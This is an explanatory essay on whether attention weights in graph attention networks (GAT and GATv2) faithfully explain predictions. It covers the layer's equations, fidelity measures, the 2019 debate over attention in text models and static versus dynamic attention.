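# Attention Weights as Explanations in Graph Neural Networks

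## How a graph attention network computes its weights

A graph attention network (GAT) is a neural network for data structured as a graph, such as a molecule or a web of citations. For each prediction, it computes an attention weight for every edge, a number that sets how much one node's information counts when the network updates its neighbour. The weights require no extra computation, and researchers in chemistry, genetics and finance often use them to explain predictions, taking a large weight to mean that the edge mattered. Other researchers doubt this interpretation, and much of the dispute depends on how the network calculates the weights.

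### Graphs and message passing

A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) gives as examples molecules, where the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds, and citation networks, where the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. The pattern of edges is called the graph structure. Each node also has node features, a list of numbers that describes, for example, the type of an atom or the words in a paper. Cora, a citation dataset used throughout this literature, contains 2,708 papers, 5,429 citations and 1,433 word features per paper. The usual task is to sort the papers into seven topics.

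A graph neural network (GNN) combines features and structure by message passing. For each node, the network gathers the neighbours' current representations (the messages), aggregates them, and feeds the result to an update function that produces the node's new representation. One such round is a layer. The first layer works on the raw features and each later layer on the previous layer's output, so after three layers a node's representation contains information from nodes three steps away. The aggregation has to be something like a sum, a mean or a maximum because the nodes of a graph have no natural order and the result should not depend on how they are numbered, as Veličković (2023) explains in *Everything is Connected*.

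GNNs perform three main tasks, which Veličković illustrates with examples from biology. In node classification, the GNN predicts a label for each node, such as the function of each protein in a network of interacting proteins. In graph classification, it pools all the node representations into one and predicts a label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. In link prediction, it uses the representations of two nodes to predict whether an edge joins them, such as an edge between a drug and a disease it might treat.

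The simplest GNNs fix the strength of each message in advance. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), a message from node $j$ to node $i$ has the weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d$ is the number of edges a node has, so the weight doesn't depend on node features. In a survey of attention-based GNNs, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) object that real graphs are noisy and often join unrelated nodes, and a rule based on edge counts can't discount those edges. Attention replaces the fixed weight with one that the network computes from the features of both nodes. A more general design computes the entire message with an arbitrary function of both nodes. Veličković notes that expressive power grows from the fixed to the general design, while interpretability, scalability or training stability declines. Attention falls between the two and keeps a single readable number per edge, which is much of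 its appeal to anyone who wants an explanation.

### The GAT layer, step by step

*Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced the layer. The paper appeared at a conference in 2018, and the model is usually dated to that year. The layer first applies a linear map, multiplying each node's features $h_i$ by a learned matrix $\mathbf{W}$ that all nodes share. The result is a new list of features whose length the designer chooses.

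Next comes the attention score, a raw number for a receiving node $i$ and a neighbour $j$. The layer places the two transformed lists end to end (the symbol ‖ below), takes the dot product with a learned vector $\mathbf{a}$, and applies LeakyReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.2:

$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\left(\mathbf{a}^{\top}[\mathbf{W}h_i \,\|\, \mathbf{W}h_j]\right)$$

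The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is the same for every edge in the graph. (GATv2, a 2022 revision of the model, differs in how it computes this score.)

The formula can be applied to any two nodes $i$ and $j$, whether or not an edge connects them. Veličković and colleagues point out that scoring every pair would discard the graph structure, so the GAT layer computes scores only for nodes in the neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_i$, which consists of $i$ and its neighbours.

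The softmax function then converts the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}_i} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights over a neighbourhood sum to one, so one weight can rise only if others in the same neighbourhood fall. The typical weight also shrinks as the number of neighbours grows, from about 1/3 for a node with two neighbours and a self-loop to about 1/100 for a node with a hundred neighbours.

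Last, the layer multiplies each neighbour's transformed features by the neighbour's weight and adds up the results, usually followed by a nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$h'_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{W}h_j\Big)$$

The score and the message use the same matrix $\mathbf{W}$. Training adjusts $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{a}$ together to reduce the error on labelled examples. The objective contains no term for the attention weights themselves, so training shapes them only through their effect on the predictions. On the citation datasets, Veličković and colleagues also randomly dropped each attention weight with probability 0.6 during training, so each node aggregated messages from a changing sample of its neighbours.

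### Self-loops, heads and layers

Node $i$ belongs to its own neighbourhood through a self-loop, which includes the node's own features in the sum. The self-loop also takes a share of the weight, so the weights on the other neighbours add up to less than one. A drawing that shows only the edges between different nodes therefore omits some of the attention, and the omitted share varies from node to node. The GAT layer in PyTorch Geometric, a standard software library, includes self-loops by default, according to the documentation page *torch_geometric.nn.conv.GATConv*.

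A GAT layer usually runs several copies of this computation in parallel. Each copy, or head, has its own $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{a}$, and so its own attention weights. Veličković and colleagues found that this made training more stable. They joined the heads' outputs end to end in the inner layers and averaged them in a final layer with several heads. Their model for Cora has two layers. The first has eight heads that produce eight numbers each, 64 in all, and the second has one head that produces a score for each topic. Each citation in Cora therefore has nine attention weights in each direction, eighteen in total. For a dataset of protein interactions, they used three layers with four, four and six heads, which gives fourteen weights per direction. Describing an edge by a single attention weight therefore requires some way of reducing these to one number.

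The learned weights improve the predictions, but by much less than using the graph does. On Cora, a network given only the words of each paper classified 55.1% of the test papers correctly, compared with 81.4% for a GCN with the same number of hidden features and 83.0% for the GAT. On the protein data, Veličković and colleagues also trained the same architecture with constant scores, so that every neighbour received equal weight. Its F1 score was 0.934 (F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1), compared with 0.973 with learned attention.

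### A worked example

In a small example, node A has two neighbours, B and C, and a self-loop. Each node has two features: A has (0, 0), B has (ln 2, 0) and C has (0, 4). The linear map is the identity, and the score is the neighbour's first feature, which corresponds to $\mathbf{a} = (0, 0, 1, 0)$. No score is negative, so LeakyReLU has no effect. The layer has one head and no final nonlinearity, and its output is the second coordinate of the weighted sum.

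| Node | Features | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Weight × second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| B | (ln 2, 0) | ln 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C | (0, 4) | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 4, gives the weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the output is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. With constant attention, each weight would be 1/3 and the output would be 4/3.

Node features enter this calculation through the score and the message. B's ln 2 enters through the score and gives B twice the weight of either other node. C's 4 enters through the message and supplies the whole output, but it doesn't affect any score. In a trained GAT, the scores and messages both use the full list of transformed features, so the same feature can enter through both.

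Graph structure also affects the weights in two ways. First, it determines which nodes are included, so a node without an edge to A gets no score and sends no message. Second, it changes the normalisation. Suppose A gains another neighbour, D, with features (0, 0). The features and scores of A, B and C stay the same, but the denominator of the softmax grows from 4 to 5. The weights on A, B, C and D are now 1/5, 2/5, 1/5 and 1/5, and the output drops to 4/5.

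The weights also depend on direction. If A's only neighbours are B and C, B and C have no neighbours besides A, every node has a self-loop, and all attention scores are equal, then the layer gives B a weight of 1/3 when it updates A, but gives A a weight of 1/2 when it updates B. The weights differ because the layer normalizes over three nodes when it updates A and over two when it updates B.

### Thicker edges

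Veličković and colleagues suggested in the original paper that analyzing the weights might help people interpret the model, as it had in machine translation. The paper includes a map of Cora in which each line's thickness is the sum of the edge's first-layer weights over all eight heads and both directions. They drew no conclusions from the map, but wrote that a proper interpretation would require knowledge of the subject matter and left it for later work. In the worked example, this method would give the line between A and B a thickness of 5/6 and the line between A and C a thickness of 3/4, which are nearly the same. Using only the weights in A's own update would make the first line twice as thick as the second, although B adds nothing to the output.

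In the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, Bahi (2026) calls attention weights a "first, if unreliable, handle on interpretability". Applied papers often interpret models through these weights without mentioning that they are unreliable. *Forecasting Equity Correlations with Hybrid Transformer Graph Neural Network* (2026), which models links between stocks, states that interpretability "arises directly from the attention mechanism" and treats the weights as the relative influence of one stock on another, though it adds that they do not imply causality. *AI-powered IC50 prediction for p53 inhibitors drug-target interaction*, a study of how strongly drug candidates act on a cancer-related protein, colours a molecule's bonds from blue to yellow, where yellow marks a large weight and, supposedly, a large influence on the prediction.

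The option `return_attention_weights`, in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gat_conv*, returns one weight per edge and head. Users choose how to turn these weights into a single thickness or colour, and their methods vary. The stock-market study averages over heads and then sums over all the edges between two sectors of the economy. *Hybrid Approach to Protein–Protein Complex Affinity Prediction* uses the last layer of a GATv2 model, sums the weights on each amino acid's incoming edges, and marks the amino acids with the highest totals as "hotspots". The weights within an amino acid's own update sum to one by construction, so these totals can differ only if they count the weights each amino acid receives in the updates of others.

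Some researchers skip the softmax. *Incorporating contextual information into KGWAS for interpretable GWAS discovery* (2026), a study that looks for genes behind disease, takes the raw attention score as an edge's contribution and keeps the highest-scoring genes for each genetic variant. Softmax preserves order, so skipping it doesn't change how edges rank within one neighbourhood. It can greatly change how edges rank across neighbourhoods, because adding 5 to every score around a node raises the raw scores but leaves the node's weights unchanged.

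In *Decoding positive selection in Mycobacterium tuberculosis with phylogeny-guided graph attention models*, Wang, Campino and colleagues (2026) took attention weights from the first of two layers and averaged them over its heads. Their nodes are 1,000 samples of tuberculosis bacteria, edges join close relatives, and the network predicts whether natural selection has favoured a given mutation. For one well-known resistance mutation, the top 10% of edges held 65.6% of the total attention, and the researchers interpret the weights as the model "selectively focusing on the most informative regions of the graph". That interpretation seems too strong for the first layer, where each node has a single feature, the presence or absence of the mutation, so a score can reflect only which of the two samples carry it and how closely related they are. Some of the concentration may also come from the normalisation,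 because even equal attention gives large weights to edges into nodes with few neighbours.

In *Graph-theoretic active learning for the closed-loop discovery of stochastic heterogeneous composites*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled self-healing concrete as a graph of pores, stones and tiny capsules of repair agent, and drew the edges with the largest weights thick and red. Those edges cluster in the thin zone around stones and capsules where cracks tend to start, and Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign of what "the network deems critical". Across 200 simulated samples, the average weight of an edge had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the concentration of mechanical stress there. This is decent evidence that the weights track something physical, but it does not show how much the network's predictions depended on the edges with the largest weights.

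## What would make an attention weight an explanation

In the study of self-healing concrete, the largest weights lay where engineers would expect cracks to start. This makes the weights believable, but an explanation also has to identify what the network used to make its prediction. Language model researchers debated this difference in 2019, and papers on graph attention still cite their arguments.

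### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

An intrinsic explanation comes from the model's own computation, while a post hoc one comes from a separate method applied to a trained model. Researchers disagree about which kind attention is. *Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation* (Bissessur, Panagiotaki and De Martini, 2025), a study of how robots recognise places, describes GAT weights as "model-intrinsic signals". *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) classes inspecting attention weights as post hoc, because it finds only correlations in a trained model and must be confirmed by experiments that disable parts of the model.

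Calling an attention weight an "intrinsic" explanation can mean that the weight is available without a separate method, or that it takes part in the computation. Both are true of a GAT, because the software returns the same number that the layer used to multiply a message. Neither guarantees that the prediction depended on an edge with a large weight.

Being able to read an attention weight doesn't make it an explanation, because the weight may not affect any prediction. For example, a layer with eight heads returns eight weights for every edge even if the next layer multiplies one head's output by zero.

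Taking part in the computation is a stronger property, but it isn't enough either. Suppose a node and all its neighbours have the same transformed features. Because the weights sum to one, any weights give the same output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a model's being "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. They want explanations from such models to face the same tests as post hoc ones.

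### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities that papers often treat as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that the model never used, which could be worse than having no explanation.

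Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it, because they would learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights. Yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model made its decisions. They therefore exclude human judgement and human-provided answers from tests of faithfulness. A faithful explanation of a mistaken prediction should show what misled the model, even if the explanation looks absurd.

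By this standard, the correlation of 0.61 between attention and mechanical stress in the concrete study supports the plausibility of the weights but not their faithfulness, which would have to be tested against the network's behaviour.

### Necessity, sufficiency and fidelity

The usual way to test faithfulness is to change the input and watch the prediction. A set of edges is necessary if the prediction changes when they are gone, and sufficient if the prediction survives when only they remain. In the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) recommend one measure for each property:

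$$\text{Fidelity+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i^{1-m_i})_{y_i}\right)$$

$$\text{Fidelity−} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i^{m_i})_{y_i}\right)$$

Here $f(G_i)_{y_i}$ is the probability the model gives to its original prediction $y_i$ for graph $G_i$, and $N$ is the number of graphs. The mask $m_i$ marks the parts of the graph in the explanation. $G_i^{1-m_i}$ is the graph without those parts, and $G_i^{m_i}$ contains only those parts. A good explanation has a high Fidelity+ (removing it lowers the probability a lot) and a low Fidelity− (keeping only it lowers the probability little). A second version of each measure counts changes in accuracy instead of probability, which makes it less sensitive.

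Attention weights are continuous, so a user has to choose how many of the top edges count as the explanation. Larger explanations tend to have higher Fidelity+, so Yuan and colleagues advise comparing methods at the same sparsity, the share of the input that the explanation leaves out. A comparison with randomly chosen edges is also essential. At a sparsity of 0.7 on a set of artificial graphs, random edges had a Fidelity+ of 0.49, and those chosen by GNNExplainer, a popular post hoc method, had 0.50.

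The example from the previous section, where node A had neighbours B and C and an output of 1, shows how these measures can contradict attention. Here the output is the score of the predicted class, the self-loop always stays, and the softmax redistributes the weights after each deletion.

| Edge taken as the explanation | Attention weight | Output without it | Fidelity+ | Output with no other neighbour | Fidelity− |
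|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to A | 1/2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C to A | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The edge from C does better on both measures with half the weight. But deleting B doubles the output, because B's share of the attention had been diluting C's message. Bissessur and colleagues use a version of fidelity that ignores the direction of the change, and the two edges tie on that version. Setting B's weight to zero without rescaling the others leaves the output at 1, as if B had no influence. Whether an edge "mattered" therefore depends on what counts as removing it and on whether opposing influences count.

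### The dispute over text

In the language models in the 2019 dispute, an encoder turns each word into a list of numbers, an attention layer computes a weighted sum of these lists, and a final layer makes the prediction. The encoder is usually a BiLSTM, a network that reads the text in both directions, so each word's list also contains information about the surrounding words.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

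For the first test, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention, by gradient (how sensitive the output is to each word, with the attention weights held fixed) and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. With a BiLSTM, the average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the dataset and class. On IMDb film reviews it was 0.37, and the correlation between attention and leaving words out was about 0.3. Gradients and leaving words out usually agreed with each other better than either did with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65.

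For the second test, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the output by at most 0.01 in classification tasks. Both methods often left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the model put much of its attention on the word "waste", but moving that attention to "was" gave the same prediction. The clearest exceptions were patients whom the model classed as diabetic from their hospital records. A few words identify these patients, and shifting attention away from those words changed the prediction.

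Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked more narrowly whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer itself. They set weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and ran the classifier again. Removing the item with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class, even though each item in these models was a whole sentence and most documents had only a few.

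Serrano and Smith then removed items from the top of a ranking downwards until the predicted class changed. The better the ranking, the fewer removals this should take. In every model with an encoder that mixed information between words, ranking by gradient took fewer removals than ranking by attention on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the reverse. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance, which fits their results.

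Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. They first retrained the models with equal weights on all words. On two news datasets the F1 score barely fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so they dropped both datasets, which are of little use for studying attention.

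They next trained a complete model, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. On all four remaining datasets, they found adversaries with about the same F1 score as the original and clearly different weights. The differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had produced by changing each text's weights separately.

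The final experiment tested whether the weights were useful to another model. This model was a simple network that sees each word in isolation, trained with its attention weights fixed in advance. The table gives F1 scores.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, BiLSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
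| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every dataset, and the adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on two of the four. This is good evidence that learned weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because weights can be high for words that are informative for the task even if the BiLSTM did not rely on those words.

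### "Different weights give the same prediction, so the weights do not explain it"

This argument is the best-known product of the dispute. It needs four premises:

1. Very different weights would have given nearly the same prediction.
2. Those weights are as good a candidate for the explanation as the model's own.
3. At most one of the conflicting candidates can be the explanation.
4. What holds for the tested texts and models holds for attention in general.

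Wiegreffe and Pinter dispute the claim that such weights exist, pointing out that Jain and Wallace inserted them by hand, separately for each text, and did not show that any model would produce them. Many combinations of weights will give the same result when chosen this way, because an average IMDb review has 179 words and a classifier with two classes reduces all 179 weighted representations to one number. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also built complete adversarial models that produce different weights with similar predictions, so the premise holds in a weaker form.

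The second premise is weaker. The model computed its original weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others, while the alternatives came from outside the model. Jain and Wallace concede that the attention layer may be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. For patients without diabetes, they varied widely, which makes the adversarial weights less remarkable but also makes the original weights look partly accidental, so this reply doesn't do much to support attention as an explanation. Showing that the weights came from the model also doesn't show that the prediction depended on them. If shuffling them leaves the output unchanged, their particular values were not necessary.

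On exclusivity, Jain and Wallace say that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that attention provides *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one. Some predictions have several sufficient causes. Serrano and Smith mention questions about sport in which any of several sentences would reveal the topic. Jain and Wallace accept this possibility but would want the model to highlight all the sufficient causes. Softmax makes that difficult because the causes would have to share a fixed total of attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept exclusivity as a fair requirement if "explanation" means understanding how the whole model connects inputs to outputs.

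The generalisation is the weakest premise. Jain and Wallace's results differ between encoders and between patients with and without diabetes. Jacovi and Goldberg add that any explanation simplifies the model, so a critic who looks hard enough can always find inputs where the two differ. Instead of calling an explanation faithful or not, they would assess how faithful it is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. They also trace part of the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace assume that similar inputs with similar predictions should have similar explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so they look for a whole rival model.

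The argument rules out reading an explanation directly from untested weights, but it does not show that every attention model's weights are unfaithful. The exceptions suggest that weights are most informative when little mixing happens before the attention layer and a few inputs decide the outcome.

### Later work on text

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the literature that followed. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical analysis, Bibal and colleagues argue that whether attention can serve as an explanation depends heavily on the task. The 2024 paper also notes how much both sides of the original dispute relied on experiments.

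Theoretical work has not settled whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey and Vashisht, 2022) studies classification tasks in which only a small part of the input determines the answer, so a correct explanation exists by design. It shows that ordinary training can produce models that classify accurately while attending to the wrong part, and that encouraging sparse attention, with most weights near zero, reduces the problem. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) argues that earlier formal proofs against attention as explanation in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are incorrect. It isolates the part of the attention weights that affects the output, called efficient attention, and reports that this part gives minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for the prediction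 in tasks that depend on context. This result concerns the processed weights rather than the raw weights that most users plot.

Other researchers changed the attention mechanism or corrected the weights afterwards. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several such methods, including guided training, sparse attention, and accounting for the size of the vectors that the weights multiply. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why the faithfulness of attention matters at all when other methods already measure the importance of inputs.

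### From sentences to graphs

Veličković and colleagues wrote the GAT paper before this dispute, and described the attention score as indicating the "importance" of one node's features to another. They hoped the weights would aid interpretation, and cited a qualitative analysis of machine translation as precedent. Such an analysis can show that weights look sensible, but not that a prediction depends on them.

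Much of the dispute over attention weights in text models also applies to GATs. A GAT can give a large weight to a message that has no effect on the output, and different weights can produce the same output. Three differences between text models and GATs affect how far the results on text apply.

Neighbourhoods in a graph are fixed and often small. In Cora, a paper has about four neighbours on average, so with the self-loop a head distributes its attention over about five nodes, compared with 179 words in a film review. The output also has seven classes instead of two. This leaves fewer alternative weights that preserve the prediction, unless the neighbours send similar messages, in which case almost any weights preserve it.

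Matamoros Aragon, Zoppis and Manzoni (2023), in *When Attention Turn To Be Explanation*, repeated the shuffling test on a GAT-style network that recommends films. Unlike Jain and Wallace, they saw the predicted scores change. Their evidence is a visual comparison for 20 users and 250 films. They had also trained the network with an extra objective that pulled the attention weights towards the users' actual ratings, so an ordinary GAT might behave differently.

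Predictions on a graph also share edges. In a text classifier, each weight belongs to one document and one prediction, but in a two-layer GAT, the first-layer weight from C to A is used in the predictions for A and all of A's neighbours. The weight has the same value in each prediction, even if C's message is decisive for one of these nodes and irrelevant to another. A fidelity test therefore has to specify the target node.

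Finally, most GATs have only two or three layers. The first layer attends to features not yet mixed with those of other nodes, much like the text models that process each word separately, in which attention agreed better with other measures. The second layer attends to representations that combine each node with its direct neighbours. Serrano and Smith tested a similar encoder, which mixes each word only with the few words next to it, and found that the predicted class changed after fewer removals than with a recurrent encoder. These results give some reason to expect attention to explain predictions better in a shallow GNN than in a BiLSTM. However, the text experiments examined attention just before the final classifier, whereas a GAT's first-layer weights affect the output only through another layer of attention.

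Depth creates a further problem for explanations that give each edge one number. They seem to imply that the effects of the edges add up, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (Wang, Yao et al., 2022) measures unfaithfulness as $\mathbb{E}[(\Delta p - \Delta F)^2]$, where $\Delta F$ is the change in the model's output after a small random change to the graph and $\Delta p$ is the change the explanation predicts. The paper proves that the output of a graph convolutional network with ReLU activations is locally linear in the node features, but not in the edges once there is more than one convolutional layer. Fixed, additive edge scores therefore cannot predict the effect of every small change to the edges. In a GAT, even one layer is nonlinear in the edges because of the softmax, as deleting B in the worked example shows.

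Plausibility is also harder to judge for graphs than for text. Anyone can see why "waste" might indicate a bad review, but Yuan and colleagues point out that few people can tell whether a highlighted part of a molecule makes sense, and that in some fields even experts do not know the right answer.

### Models without attention

Another objection is that attention weights can explain only models that have attention. The fixed weights a GCN gives to neighbors are no substitute, because they ignore node features. Someone with a trained GCN would have to train a GAT to get attention weights, and those would explain the GAT, not the GCN, even if both models made the same predictions. Post hoc methods such as GNNExplainer can be applied to both.

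Choosing a GAT for its weights can also reduce accuracy. *Ex-GraphRAG* (Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues, 2026) compared GNNs that help a language model answer biomedical questions from a graph of known facts. On the larger graphs, which included facts several steps away, the top answer was right for 34.1% of questions with GIN, a GNN without attention, and for 28.2% with a GAT. On smaller graphs, the GAT did slightly better than GIN, with 29.7% against 29.2%.

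Being limited to one architecture makes attention less widely useful, but it doesn't make it less faithful, since a method can work for only one architecture and may still describe that architecture correctly. The restriction doesn't matter to a researcher who has already chosen a GAT, but it does to someone who wants to compare explanations across several kinds of GNN.

### How recent papers describe the dispute

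Papers from 2025 and 2026 cite the same few studies of text and draw different conclusions. In *Concept Graph Convolutions*, Magister and Liò (2026), the latter a co-author of the original GAT paper, call it "contested" whether attention provides valid explanations and say designers should treat it with care. Their new layer still uses attention, but with a single head, which they consider the easiest to interpret. They discuss a study by Akula and Zhu in which attention did not increase people's trust compared with other explanations, and rightly note that it did not test faithfulness.

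Kor Sade and colleagues are more negative. They list attention among post hoc methods and write that "the consensus remains that attention weights are unreliable as faithful attributions". They reserve the word "intrinsic" for models whose output is an exact sum of contributions from individual nodes, and a GAT's output is not such a sum. "Consensus" seems too strong, because much of the evidence they cite comes from BiLSTMs and because Wiegreffe and Pinter, whom they also cite, reached a more mixed conclusion.

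Bissessur and colleagues tested the attention weights of their own model, which recognises locations in a simulated office from the objects visible there and includes a GATv2 layer with three heads. When they removed one type of object at a time, accuracy fell most for the types whose removal also shifted the attention most. They then measured necessity and sufficiency for four ways of ranking the objects. Integrated Gradients did best. Attention came second when the explanation contained only a few nodes, and did worse as the explanation grew. The test provides better evidence about this model than any result on film reviews. However, it covers one model in one artificial office and ranks nodes instead of edges, so it provides little evidence about GATs in general.

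## Whether the weights can tell relevant neighbours from irrelevant ones

Attention weights can help explain a prediction only if the network can give relevant neighbours more weight than irrelevant ones. The original GAT often can't, because each head ranks all nodes in the same order, whichever node receives the messages. GATv2 removes this restriction. Both versions still compute their weights from node features, so noisy features can make the weights nearly equal, or large for irrelevant neighbours.

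### Static and dynamic attention

*How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2021) describes attention in terms of queries and keys. The query is the node that receives messages, and the keys are the nodes it can attend to. An attention mechanism is a family of scoring functions, one for each setting of the learned parameters.

- Attention is static if, for every function in the family, there is one key that no query scores below any other key.
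- Attention is dynamic if, however one assigns a key to each query, the family contains a function with which every query scores its assigned key above all the others.

The proof that a GAT head is static takes a few lines. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ in the GAT score has one half that multiplies the receiving node's features and another that multiplies the neighbour's. Calling these halves $\mathbf{a}_1$ and $\mathbf{a}_2$, the score becomes

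$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}(s_i + t_j), \qquad s_i = \mathbf{a}_1^{\top}\mathbf{W}h_i, \quad t_j = \mathbf{a}_2^{\top}\mathbf{W}h_j$$

The term $s_i$ is the same for all of node $i$'s neighbours. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so the neighbour with the largest $t_j$ gets the largest weight. Since $t_j$ doesn't depend on $i$, nodes that share neighbours rank them in the same order.

The receiving node's features can only change how equal the weights are. They lose even this effect if all the sums $s_i + t_j$ are positive, because LeakyReLU then changes nothing and $s_i$ cancels in the softmax. The ratio between the weights of neighbours $j$ and $k$ is then $e^{t_j - t_k}$ for every receiving node. If all the sums are negative, the ratio is $e^{0.2(t_j - t_k)}$, so the neighbours keep the same order but their weights are closer together.

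Suppose two papers, P and Q, both cite R and S. Each paper has a single feature, which is 1 for P and R, the biology papers, and −1 for Q and S, the physics papers. P should attend to R, and Q to S. No GAT head can do both, because for both P and Q it gives more weight to whichever of R and S has the larger $t_j$, or equal weight if they tie.

GATv2 applies $\mathbf{a}$ after LeakyReLU instead of before it:

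$$e_{ij} = \mathbf{a}^{\top}\,\text{LeakyReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}[h_i \,\|\, h_j]\right)$$

The score now comes from a small neural network that takes both nodes' features as input. With four hidden units, it can compute $0.8(|h_i + h_j| - |h_i - h_j|)$, which is positive when the two features have the same sign and negative when they differ. The table compares this score with a GAT head that computes $\text{LeakyReLU}(h_i + h_j)$, leaving out self-loops.

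| Receiving node | Neighbour | GAT score | GAT weight | GATv2 score | GATv2 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (1) | R (1) | 2 | 0.88 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| P (1) | S (−1) | 0 | 0.12 | −1.6 | 0.04 |
| Q (−1) | R (1) | 0 | 0.60 | −1.6 | 0.04 |
| Q (−1) | S (−1) | −0.4 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.96 |

Brody and colleagues prove that GATv2 is dynamic for any set of nodes, using the theorem that a wide enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

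Within a head of a GAT, a large weight on the edge from R to P means that R ranks high for every node it is joined to, so anyone who reads the weight as R's importance to P learns little about P in particular.

Averaging over heads can hide this. If a second GAT head computes $\text{LeakyReLU}(-h_i - h_j)$, it ranks S above R for both papers. The average over the two heads gives R a weight of 0.64 for P and 0.36 for Q, so the averaged weights favour the relevant neighbour for each paper, even though each head ranks R and S the same way for both. This happens only because how unequal each head's weights are differs between P and Q.

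### The dictionary-lookup experiment

Brody and colleagues designed a task that requires dynamic attention. Each graph has $k$ key nodes, which carry an attribute (a letter) and a value (a number), and $k$ query nodes, which carry only an attribute. Every query node is joined to every key node. The network must predict each query node's value by finding the key node with the same attribute. Attributes and values are paired differently in each graph, so the network can't memorise the pairs. One layer is enough to solve the task, which rules out problems that come from depth.

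A GAT with one head failed to fit even the training graphs, for any $k$ and no matter how long it trained. With eight heads, it fitted the training graphs but did poorly on new ones. GATv2 with one head reached 100% accuracy on both sets, even with 100 keys.

The correct explanation is known here because only one key node holds the answer to each query. In an example with ten queries and ten keys, the GAT gave its largest weight to the eighth key for all ten queries, which was the wrong neighbour for nine of them. Those weights may still be faithful, since the layer did take most of its information from the eighth key. This helps to explain why its predictions were wrong.

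Real graphs don't always need dynamic attention. Veličković told Brody and colleagues that he had designed GAT for datasets such as Cora, which may have a single ranking of generally important nodes. On a large protein graph whose nodes average 597 neighbours, GAT's AUROC rose from 0.708 with one head to 0.786 with eight, while GATv2 reached 0.772 with one head. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) This fits the idea that GAT needs several heads to make up for its fixed rankings.

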